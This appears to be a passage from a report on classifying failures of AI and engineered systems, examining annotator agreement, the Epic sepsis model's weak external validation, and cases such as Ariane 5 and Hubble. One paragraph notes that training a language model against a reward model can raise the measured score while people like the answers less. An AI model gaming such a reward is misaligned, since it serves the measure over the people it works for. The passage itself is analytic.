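Much of the disagreement between schemes is only apparent, because their headings describe different things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that errors, harms, risks and failures of function are not interchangeable as units of classification. A scheme may classify any of these, and two schemes that classify different things cannot contradict each other.

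Engineering and robustness overlap because Raji and colleagues define engineering failures by where the flaw came from and post-deployment failures by when it showed. Engineering failures go back to decisions during development, while post-deployment failures occur only once a model meets outside conditions after release. A flaw that a bad test misses will often qualify as both, since it came from development and shows after release. The chain from dependable computing avoids this overlap by separating the creation of a fault from its activation.

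Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, see no harm in having several taxonomies, because they address different aspects of an incident, such as its cause or the harm it did. The AI Incident Database hosts several on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, although nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues are right about separate taxonomies, but overlapping headings within a single list are more of a problem, because readers take them for alternatives and add up the cases under each. If one analyst filed 100 badly tested systems under implementation and another filed the same 100 under robustness, their statistics would suggest different problems.

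Translating one scheme into another does not solve this. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) matches a new list of agent failures to the one by Cemri and colleagues, and calls the match "many-to-one and approximate". For example, "scope distortion" and "instruction over evidence" in the new list are both closest to "disobey task specification" in the older one. Some failures in each list have no counterpart in the other. An analyst who converted the newer labels into the older ones would lose detail and could not convert them back.

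### Whether people choose the same labels

People who classify public incidents often have to guess at the cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a scheme called GMF, for goals, methods and failures. An annotator records what a system was for, how it worked and which technical causes could explain the failure. Each label is either "known", which means nearly certain, or "potential", which means roughly more likely than not to be relevant. Annotators gave a first batch of 41 incidents an average of 3.78 technical causes each.

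Of all labels, 51.32% were only "potential". The share was probably higher for causes, because this figure also includes goals, which news reports nearly always reveal. An average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes. If every goal was "known", about 61% of the method and cause labels were only "potential". Because incidents tended to have several possible causes and annotators had little certainty about them, a database that allowed only one cause per incident would record many guesses as facts.

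Other studies have measured whether two people choose the same label. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 failures into "robustness" and "engineering", and each chooses "robustness" 80 times. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

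$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which the two people agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people agree on 84 of the 100 cases, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means they achieved only half of the possible improvement on chance.

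In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) of Microsoft studied 156 serious incidents in a service that runs AI models for customers. They report a kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, of 0.89. Two people first labelled about a fifth of the incidents and used their disagreements to improve a rulebook with four categories: infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. The researchers had 31 of the incidents labelled again to check the labels.

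The sample was small, and the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Ranganathan and colleagues report raw agreement of about 90%. About 60% of all their incidents fell into one category and 20% into another. If the sample had a similar mix, 28 matches out of 31 would give a kappa of only 0.83. A kappa of 0.89 would take 29 matches, so a single incident changes the result noticeably.

These incidents were also easier to label than most in a public database. The engineers had logs, error codes and internal reports, and the rulebook lists concrete events such as time-outs, crashes and memory leaks. None of the four categories is meant for a model that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers because its developers tested it on the wrong people. The high kappa is good evidence that engineers can agree on how to label crashes, but not that they would agree on how to label the face-matching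 model.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports this reading. Two people sorted 30 cases in which AI judges had wrongly assessed an agent's work on a phone, using written definitions of seven causes. They also had a record of the agent's actions, the correct verdict and the judges' reasoning. They agreed on 29 cases (kappa 0.957), which the paper attributes to defining the categories by concrete, observable behaviour. By contrast, when two reviewers sorted papers about software failures for Feinbube and colleagues, they had to separate faults from the conditions that activate them, and they initially disagreed on 73 of 156 papers.

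Bajaj reports perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1.00, on 20 incidents. The second annotator, an engineer at Meta, saw only the definitions and the incident descriptions. But two people who disagree on one case in ten in the long run would still agree on 20 in a row about one time in eight. Bajaj also discloses that the annotator was not fully independent, having written one of the studies of AI agents that Bajaj cites. The sample contained no incident that Bajaj had labelled operational, so it hardly tested the distinction between a misleading test and a missing one.

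The annotator noted four borderline incidents. One, an error by a Waymo car in unusual lighting, is close to the face-matching case. It could have counted as model drift or an evaluation failure, and both people chose evaluation because, according to the description, a gap in the test data caused the error. In two others, a model had invented legal advice or citations. The cause was the model's behaviour, but both chose safety and compliance because of the legal consequences. They agreed in every case, but they classified the Waymo incident by its cause and the legal ones by their effects.

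Agreement can also come from discussion. Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84, but only after their two coders reconciled their differences over two rounds. The coders could reach a common view, but the kappa does not measure how often two people who had the same definitions but had not discussed them would choose the same label.

### Agreement on the wrong categories

Even a perfect kappa would not show that a scheme's categories are right. Suppose two people classify the skin-cancer app using Arnold and Toner's definitions, and two others use Bajaj's. The first pair might both say "robustness" and the second pair "evaluation". Over a hundred such cases, kappa could be 1 within each pair even though the two pairs never gave the same answer. Kappa measures whether people apply a definition consistently, and they can do that with a definition that hides the cause of a failure.

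A rule for doubtful cases can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared first in the written summary. This rule is easy to follow, but it leaves the choice to whoever wrote the summary. A reader following it would blame the model if the summary began "The model confused women's faces, which the tests had hardly covered", but would blame the tests if it began "The tests hardly covered women, whose faces the model confused".

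A better check on a set of categories is whether they lead people to repairs that work. Ranganathan and colleagues report that their taxonomy guided several changes, such as sending requests to machines with spare capacity, and that these changes reduced the impact of incidents and sped up recovery. This is a company's account of its own service, but it is better evidence of the categories' value than the kappa.

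In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) describe a method meant to tell developers when they can stop testing. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. Developers have to decide what counts as a new kind, and one option Li and colleagues suggest is to call a failure new if no existing fix would deal with it.

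How a company groups failures affects how soon testing can end. If the face-matching company treated every wrong name as the same kind of failure, it would find no new kinds after the first mistake, and the calculated risk would soon look small. If it grouped failures by the repair they need, the ten wrong answers on women would count as a separate kind once the engineers saw that adjusting the model for men did not help. The company would then have a reason to collect more photographs of women before selling the model to the police.

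## The Epic sepsis model under each classification

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, therefore offers a model meant to warn staff early. The model did much worse in an outside test than in Epic's own, and how to classify the failure depends on which explanation is right.

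### What Epic built

The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item in a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Each *x* is an item from the record and each *b* is a weight. "Penalised" means training discourages large weights. The items include vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, procedures and medication. The model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

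Epic developed the model with data from three health systems, covering 405,000 patient encounters according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic labeled cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

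Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. If we pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the first a higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{sepsis}}>s_{\text{none}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{sepsis}}=s_{\text{none}})$$

An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the alert threshold does not affect it.

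An early test at five Colorado hospitals gave a similar result. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, studied 8,206 hospital stays from 2017 and found an AUC of 0.73 for the model, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. They also identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and one of them worked for Epic. But they found that the model's score reached 5 a median of 7 hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

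### The 2021 study and Epic's reply

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. They identified sepsis by clinical criteria, such as signs of organ dysfunction, rather than by billing codes alone. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

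The AUC was 0.63. With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

MedCity News (2021) misread the AUC when it wrote that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93%. The study also found that the model raised alerts for 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These were 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, including those that clinicians treated in time. In one passage, Wong and colleagues mistakenly describe them as 7% of the patients with sepsis whom a clinician missed, and MedCity News and Jercich repeat this.

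Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's favour, since staff might otherwise have missed them. They account for about one in 38 of the stays with an alert. Epic also objected that the researchers had used a low threshold and a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss more than 67% of cases and could not raise the AUC. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the hospital's committee had chosen it for alerts.

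Epic has a better argument in the comparison with what hospitals used before, since a model can fall short of its maker's figures and still be an improvement. Its director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the Colorado hospitals had 19% fewer alerts with the model than with their older score.

### Later tests

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) again tested the Epic model at Michigan Medicine, using data from 77,582 hospital stays. It calculated the model's performance three times, each time including a different set of the model's scores.

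| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. Among patients who had an alert before any such order, 5% went on to develop sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that point carried almost no information. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

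Other researchers found that the results depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and a later review lists theirs among several studies that found poor performance.

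Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Its labels follow Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the original and updated versions of the Epic sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the updated version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the updated version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. However, they had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first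 hour without a blood count. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

The new figures also depend on whether the model is scored once per stay or hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 hour by hour, with about 24 false alerts for every true one in the hourly assessment. The per-stay method, which is the usual one, takes the highest score in the hours just before sepsis and ignores earlier false alarms in the same patient. Its AUC is also higher because patients without sepsis had shorter stays, a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left less time for a false alarm.

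### A mistaken summary of the 2021 study

Raji and colleagues classify the case as an implementation failure. They report that the model was badly calibrated for other hospitals and that it "discriminated against under-represented demographics". A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match how often the event occurs. Calibration was poor in the 2021 study, but that study covered one medical centre.

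The second claim looks like a misunderstanding of the "poor discrimination" that Wong and colleagues found. In statistics, the term means that a model is bad at telling patients with a condition from those without it, which is what the AUC measures. None of the study's main outcomes compared demographic groups. Two later studies did compare racial groups, and neither found a marked disadvantage for any of them, but both tested the second version of the model, so the question remains open for the first.

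Raji and colleagues conclude from the case that testing before deployment "may have been insufficient" to estimate real-world performance. This conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about demographics.

### Labels based on what clinicians had noticed

Suppose a patient has sepsis, nobody recognises it and the hospital never bills for it. Epic's labels count this patient as not having sepsis, so training lowers the scores of similar patients. Yet Epic said in its reply that the model was meant to identify patients who are harder to recognise and might otherwise be missed. Labels that count such patients as non-septic are wrong for that task, even if everyone applies them faithfully, so this is a design failure. It would also fit Arnold and Toner's "failure of specification", because Epic trained the model for the wrong goal.

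Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. If he is right, the model may have passed verification against Epic's definition but failed validation against what hospitals needed.

Epic defended itself by saying that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist" when it developed the first model, according to a press report copied in the AI Incident Database. That may well be true of when the model was trained. But Sepsis-3 was published in February 2016 and the Colorado hospitals got their licence in 2017, so Epic probably had time to test the model against the new definition before many hospitals depended on the scores.

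The AUC can change considerably with the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same scores from a locally trained copy of the second version. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. That 0.09 spread in AUC is smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures for the first version and the Michigan result, so the definition could plausibly explain some of the gap but perhaps not all.

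Epic has adopted new labels, which are the natural fix but only partly solve the problem. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats still counts as healthy. The labeled onset may also be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At one of the four health systems in the 2026 comparison, the new model's median warning came only 1.9 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

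### Inputs that reveal a clinician's suspicion

The first model used antibiotics as an input. If an antibiotic order is one of the *x*s in the formula and has a positive weight, the score rises as soon as a doctor places the order. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the 2024 study, suspects that some of the data encode clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally". With labels that date sepsis from a clinician's intervention, training would reward such inputs.

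The fall from 0.87 to 0.47 is the main evidence, but it overstates how much the model relied on clinicians' behaviour, because there is also less information about a patient early on. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. When they excluded scores from after treatment began, both models predicted sepsis poorly. The simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By a rough estimate, 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop came from predicting earlier, with less data, and the other 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians' behaviour.

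This too is a design failure, since choosing the inputs is part of the plan. It is a poor example of a robustness failure because the hospital, the patients and the model were the same in all three rows of the table. Local retraining would not help much either, because a model retrained on the same inputs and labels would learn to follow the local doctors.

The appropriate fix is to remove the revealing inputs, or to train and test only on data from before treatment. It is unclear how far Epic did this. Wong and colleagues (2026) credit the second version with addressing earlier concerns about method, but Dutta and colleagues still list medication among its inputs. At the four health systems, counting only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis lowered the AUC by no more than about 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues worked, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when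 only scores from before the first lactate order counted, but it did not fall when the cutoff was antibiotics or cultures.

### Differences between hospitals

The case for a robustness failure is that the model's performance varied between hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that an editorial published with the 2021 study argued that a model may succeed in one setting and fail in another, as appeared to have happened at Michigan. The old model's scores at four health systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, which is good evidence for this because the researchers used one definition of sepsis throughout. At the best site, it did slightly better than Epic had claimed.

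Some of the spread may come from the mix of patients. At Mass General Brigham, the second version had an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis. A hospital with many such visits will get a higher AUC from the same model, even if the model is no better at judging seriously ill patients.

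Epic sold the model to hundreds of hospitals, so its intended conditions presumably included large centres with very sick patients. If so, a failure there is both a design failure and a robustness failure. It would be only a robustness failure if Epic had restricted the model to hospitals like the three that supplied its data.

Local retraining and local thresholds are the fixes that follow most directly. To catch 60% of cases with the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. It is less certain that retraining improves the model's ranking of patients. All four health systems retrained the model before the 2026 comparison, so it included no copy without local retraining. Tuttle and colleagues tested such a copy, and its AUC of 0.86 per stay falls within the range of the retrained ones. This suggests that the other changes account for much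 of the improvement, though the hospitals and methods differed.

### Testing before release

Epic's data covered 405,000 encounters, enough that chance errors would be tiny, but they came from only three health systems, a small sample of the hundreds of hospitals that later used the model. The choice of which scores to count may have mattered more than the small number of health systems. With all scores counted, the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.87, above the range Epic reported, so by that measure Michigan's patients were not unusually difficult for the model.

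Bennett and colleagues discovered the late alerts by comparing them with the time of the first lactate test. Hospital records contain the time of every order, so finding the problem did not require new technology. The fault was therefore not field-intrinsic, and if Epic did not make such a comparison before release, "bad testing" is a fair description. Siva Kumar and colleagues' "incomplete testing" and Bajaj's "evaluation failure" both fit. "Implementation failure" fits only if Epic had planned a better test and somebody failed to carry it out, and there is no public evidence of that. Testing in more hospitals, and on scores from before treatment, would have given buyers a more accurate figure without changing the model's weights.

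### What the public record cannot decide

The most important missing fact is which scores Epic counted to get 0.76 to 0.83. If it counted only scores up to the clinician's intervention, the closest Michigan figure is 0.47, and the gap must come from the labels or the hospitals. If it also counted later scores, the closest figure is 0.87, and timing alone could explain why Epic's result looked so good. Epic says its accuracy measurements and training information are on a customer website, so some hospitals may be able to find out which scores were counted.

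It is also not known what Epic's test plan required, or what its contracts said about the kinds of hospital the model was for. The test plan would help to distinguish a design failure from an implementation failure, and the contracts would help to distinguish a design failure from a robustness failure. The second version's success does not show which kind of failure the first version had, because Epic changed the labels, the type of model and the scope for local training together. It is also unclear how many patients, if any, were treated later than they would have been without the model. The Michigan studies measured how well the model ranked patients and raised alerts, and a doctor might still have noticed sepsis in a patient the model missed.

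## Does bad testing cause a failure or only miss it?

The plan behind the first Epic model was flawed, and Epic's test of it was probably inadequate. Anyone choosing one label for such a case must decide whether the test helped cause the failure or only missed an existing fault. A thought experiment helps because it can change only the testing.

### Three companies with the same model

Ash, Birch and Cedar are made-up companies that sell hospitals a model for reading doses from scanned prescriptions. They all downloaded it from the same public website, so their copies are identical. The model drops the decimal point if a crease in the paper runs through the number, which happens in one scan in 500. Each company tests the model before selling it:

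- Ash tries 1,500 scans, picked at random from hospital files. By chance, none has a crease in the wrong place, and Ash finds no errors.
- Birch tries 50 scans and finds no errors.
- Cedar tries 1,500 scans, finds three errors, works out that creases cause them, and sells the model anyway without telling anyone.

In each company's hospitals, the model later reads 2.5 mg as 25 mg, and a patient gets ten times the right dose.

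If a flaw affects a share *q* of scans, a test of *n* random scans misses it with probability

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n$$

With *q* at 1/500, this probability is 5% for a test of Ash's size and 90% for one of Birch's, so Ash was unlucky, but Birch's result was to be expected from such a small test.

Birch's model is the same file as Ash's, so it would be odd to call it less robust. If the failures belong in different classes, the difference must come from what the companies did. Birch ran a worse test than Ash. Cedar's test was as good as Ash's, but Cedar wrongly sold the model after seeing the result. The British police forces that pressed for a face-matching system with a known bias were in roughly Cedar's position.

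Now suppose the model goes wrong only on a kind of paper that hospitals first bought after the release. No sample of older prescriptions would contain it, so Ash and Birch would both miss the flaw. Birch would still have tested badly, because 50 correct readings rule out only error rates above about 6% (with 95% confidence). But a better test would not have prevented the overdose, so bad testing can come before a failure without contributing to it.

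### Testing as part of building

One argument makes Birch's failure an implementation failure:

1. Building a system includes testing it.
2. A company that tests badly has therefore carried out part of the building wrongly.
3. An implementation failure is one that occurs because somebody carried out a reasonable plan wrongly.
4. Birch's failure is therefore an implementation failure.

Raji and colleagues seem to reason this way when they list poor testing under implementation. The first premise is hard to dispute, because dependability engineers count everything up to the acceptance tests as development.

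The second premise is weaker. If Birch's manager planned a test of 50 scans and an employee ran it, they followed a flawed plan. The premise holds only if the plan called for more scans and the employee stopped early.

The word "because" in the third premise is harder to defend. Ash's copy of the model also drops decimal points, so Birch's test did not cause that fault. A supporter of the argument can reply that the model could harm patients only after Birch released it, and that Birch would probably have repaired or withheld it after a test of 1,500 scans, so the bad test is one cause of the overdose, much as a missing guard rail is one cause of a fall. This is a good reply, but it also applies to a pharmacist who did not question the dose, and nobody would call the pharmacist's lapse an implementation failure of the software.

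Sometimes, though, a test does create the flaw. In 1990 NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope with a main mirror that was too flat in the centre, which blurred its images. NASA's Rodney, in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, traces the error to the assembly of a reflective null corrector, an optical device for checking the mirror's shape. According to Sky at Night Magazine's *What was wrong with Hubble's mirror, and how was it fixed?*, someone had mismeasured the position of the device's lens. The device guided the polishing machine, which gave the mirror a smooth surface with the wrong curve. This was an implementation failure, because a badly assembled test device caused the mirror to depart from its plan.

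AI developers run a similar risk when they use test results to choose what to release. Suppose the face-matching company had also trained the alternative model that is wrong on 3% of both men and women. On a test made up mostly of men, the model it sold would probably still score slightly better, although the alternative would make far fewer mistakes in police use. If the company chose by score, the police would get the less accurate model because of the test, even though the test created neither model.

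Bad testing is more closely connected to failure when developers train a model to raise a measured score. Bajaj discusses reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training by predicting which ones people will prefer. Bajaj cites evidence that, past a certain point, the score keeps rising while people like the answers less. The wrong measure then causes the fault, because training on it changes the model's weights.

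### Tests that leave the system unchanged

The opposite argument keeps testing out of the classification:

1. What a system does in use depends on the system and the conditions it meets.
2. A test that only measures the system changes neither.
3. The system would therefore have behaved in the same way after a good test, a bad test or none.
4. Something that makes no difference to an event does not cause it.
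5. Bad testing is therefore not a cause, and the failure is one of design, implementation or robustness, whatever the test was like.

This has the advantage of giving the three identical models the same label. It also fits the chain from fault to error to failure, which has no link for tests. But the third step is true only if the company would release the system whatever the test showed, and companies usually test before release because a bad result might stop the release. The step is true of Cedar, which ignored its result, and probably false of Birch.

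On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course after about 37 seconds, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, was still running a function that Ariane 5 did not need in flight. An error occurred when this function tried to convert a number that was too large. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, and both units did so almost simultaneously because they ran the same software.

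Engineers had known that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed that these values could never grow too large. That belief was wrong for the variable that caused the loss.

No one had tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory. The Board found that engineers could have done so on the ground with simulated signals, and that this would have exposed the problem. The main reason no one did was that the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification.

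The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* gives the official conclusion that the units stopped sending guidance data because of "specification and design errors in the software". It separately states that the project's reviews and tests were inadequate. The Board also called the review process "a contributory factor in the failure", although a review, like a test, does not itself change the rocket. This counts against the view that tests cause nothing, which the first finding alone could support.

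One could save the argument by classifying the system's failure and the decision to release it separately, which is sensible but requires two labels instead of one.

### Separate records

A third argument recommends keeping a record of the flaw, another of the trigger (the condition that activated the flaw) and another of how the flaw escaped detection:

1. These can vary separately. The dose-reading models had the same flaw and trigger, but the flaw reached hospitals in a different way each time.
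2. They call for different remedies.
3. A single label can describe only one of them.
4. Investigators should therefore record all three.

The Ariane inquiry supports the second premise. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* first recommends switching off the unneeded function immediately after lift-off, which addresses the flaw. It next recommends a test facility with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible, which addresses the failure to detect the flaw. The Hubble investigators made the same division. According to Physics Today's *Hubble Investigation Board Finds Out What Went Wrong* (1990), their two main questions were how the telescope acquired the flaw and how the flaw escaped notice until after the launch.

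*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar scheme from IBM, which gives each software defect a type and a trigger. The type records what the programmer did to fix the defect. For example, a "function" defect needs a formal design change, while an "assignment" defect needs changes to a few lines of code. The trigger is the condition that allowed the defect to surface, such as a heavy workload or new hardware. Defects of the same type can have different triggers.

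Chillarege and colleagues advise against asking programmers at which stage a defect was introduced. They regard the answers as opinions, because programmers have to guess about work they may not have seen, whereas a programmer who has just fixed a defect knows what the fix was. The same objection applies to asking an investigator whether a failure was one of design or implementation. It is safer to record what people had to change and infer the type of failure from that.

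Triggers are useful for judging tests. Boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of the permitted range, were the most common trigger recorded for a class of defects that corrupted an operating system's memory. Timing had triggered only 12.4% of them, though IBM engineers commonly believed it was the main trigger. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions would therefore find more of these defects than testing on many kinds of hardware, for the same money or less. In another project, a design review found no interface problems that arose from working with other products, though the product interacted with many. None of the reviewers turned out to have experience across products, and IBM held a second review.

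*Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) also uses a fault's trigger to identify which check missed it. The paper classifies 2,770 faults that customers found in an operating system during its first two years. Only 720, or 26%, had triggers of the kind that the final system test should reproduce. The paper attributes the rest to misses in earlier design reviews, code inspections and tests of single functions. Enlarging only the final test would therefore have targeted a minority of the faults.

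| Case | Flaw | Trigger | How the flaw escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | The model drops decimal points | A crease through the number | A good test missed it by bad luck |
| Birch | The model drops decimal points | A crease through the number | The test was too small |
| Cedar | The model drops decimal points | A crease through the number | The test found it, but the company sold the model anyway |
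| Face-matching model | The weights put different women's faces too close together | A photograph of a woman | The company looked only at the average for men and women |
| Ariane 5 | An unprotected conversion, and an order to shut down after any error | Ariane 5's trajectory | Nobody tested the units on that trajectory |
| Hubble | A mirror with the wrong curve | Any observation that needed a sharp image | Technicians trusted a faulty test device and rejected other results |

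The three records are not always independent. Ariane 5's specification left out the trajectory, which made the flaw harder to notice while designing the units and was also the main reason for the missing test. An investigator who only filled in the columns would miss this connection, so the scheme needs room for a cause that explains more than one entry.

Describing a flaw by its fix also works less well for trained models, because the same flaw can be fixed in different ways. Birch could change the data by retraining its model on creased scans, or change the code by adding a rule that rejects any dose far above the normal one. And developers can treat many different faults by adding data, so recording the fix as "more data" would often tell readers little about the flaw. For AI, it seems better to record directly whether the flaw came from the data, the objective or the code.

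Even so, keeping separate records is the best of the three approaches. The records can list a bad test as a cause of harm without listing it as the cause of the fault. They can also cover unusual cases, like Hubble, in which a test produced the fault. A regulator who needs a single figure can still count the cases in any one column.

### Accidents as failures of control

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, rejects the search for a single cause. Every event has earlier causes, so the "root cause" depends on where investigators decide to stop looking. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop once they find someone they can hold responsible.

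Leveson's example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. In the computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request led to the wrong entry. They include a pilot who did not check the new course, a chart that used a different code from the computer, an airline that had not warned its pilots about duplicate codes, and the lack of a worldwide standard for the codes. Any one of them is enough to explain the step, so an investigator's choice between them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

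In Leveson's model, a system stays safe as long as people and equipment keep its behaviour within certain limits, and accidents happen when these controls are inadequate. The controls range from valves and software to design reviews, managers and regulators, and they include testing before release. On this view, Birch's bad test contributed to the overdose, but so did the crease fault, the hospital's procedures and whoever decided that 50 scans were enough.

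In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers restarting a reactor warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst inside. Everybody believed this was impossible because scientists had once shown that the two did not react. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had tested it again. The safety equipment worked as its designers intended until the pressure became too high.

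The original test of the catalyst supported its conclusion, but that conclusion was about a different material from the new catalyst, so it would be misleading to call the test bad. The failure was in the controls on changes to the plant, since the new catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. An AI company that updates a model and relies on tests of the previous version makes the same mistake.

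Leveson's approach is good for finding things to improve, but it is less useful for comparing causes, because almost every weak control qualifies as one. Her account of software also only partly fits AI. She writes that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behavior is unsafe. This describes Ariane 5's order to shut down, but nobody intended a model to drop decimal points. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that work correctly, but they consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure in its own right.

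### What reasonable testing would have found

If the missed detection gets its own record, somebody still has to decide whether the testing was bad. An obvious criterion is whether reasonable testing would have found the fault. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) applied a criterion of this kind to 119 bug reports from users of ordinary software: the office software OpenOffice, the web publishing system Nuxeo and three add-ons for the programming tool Eclipse.

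They classed 83 of the faults, or 70%, as field-intrinsic, meaning inherently hard to find before release. These came in four kinds:

- Some faults need conditions that testers cannot create. An Eclipse add-on silently ignored program code that used a new feature of the language Java, which did not exist when the developers tested the add-on.
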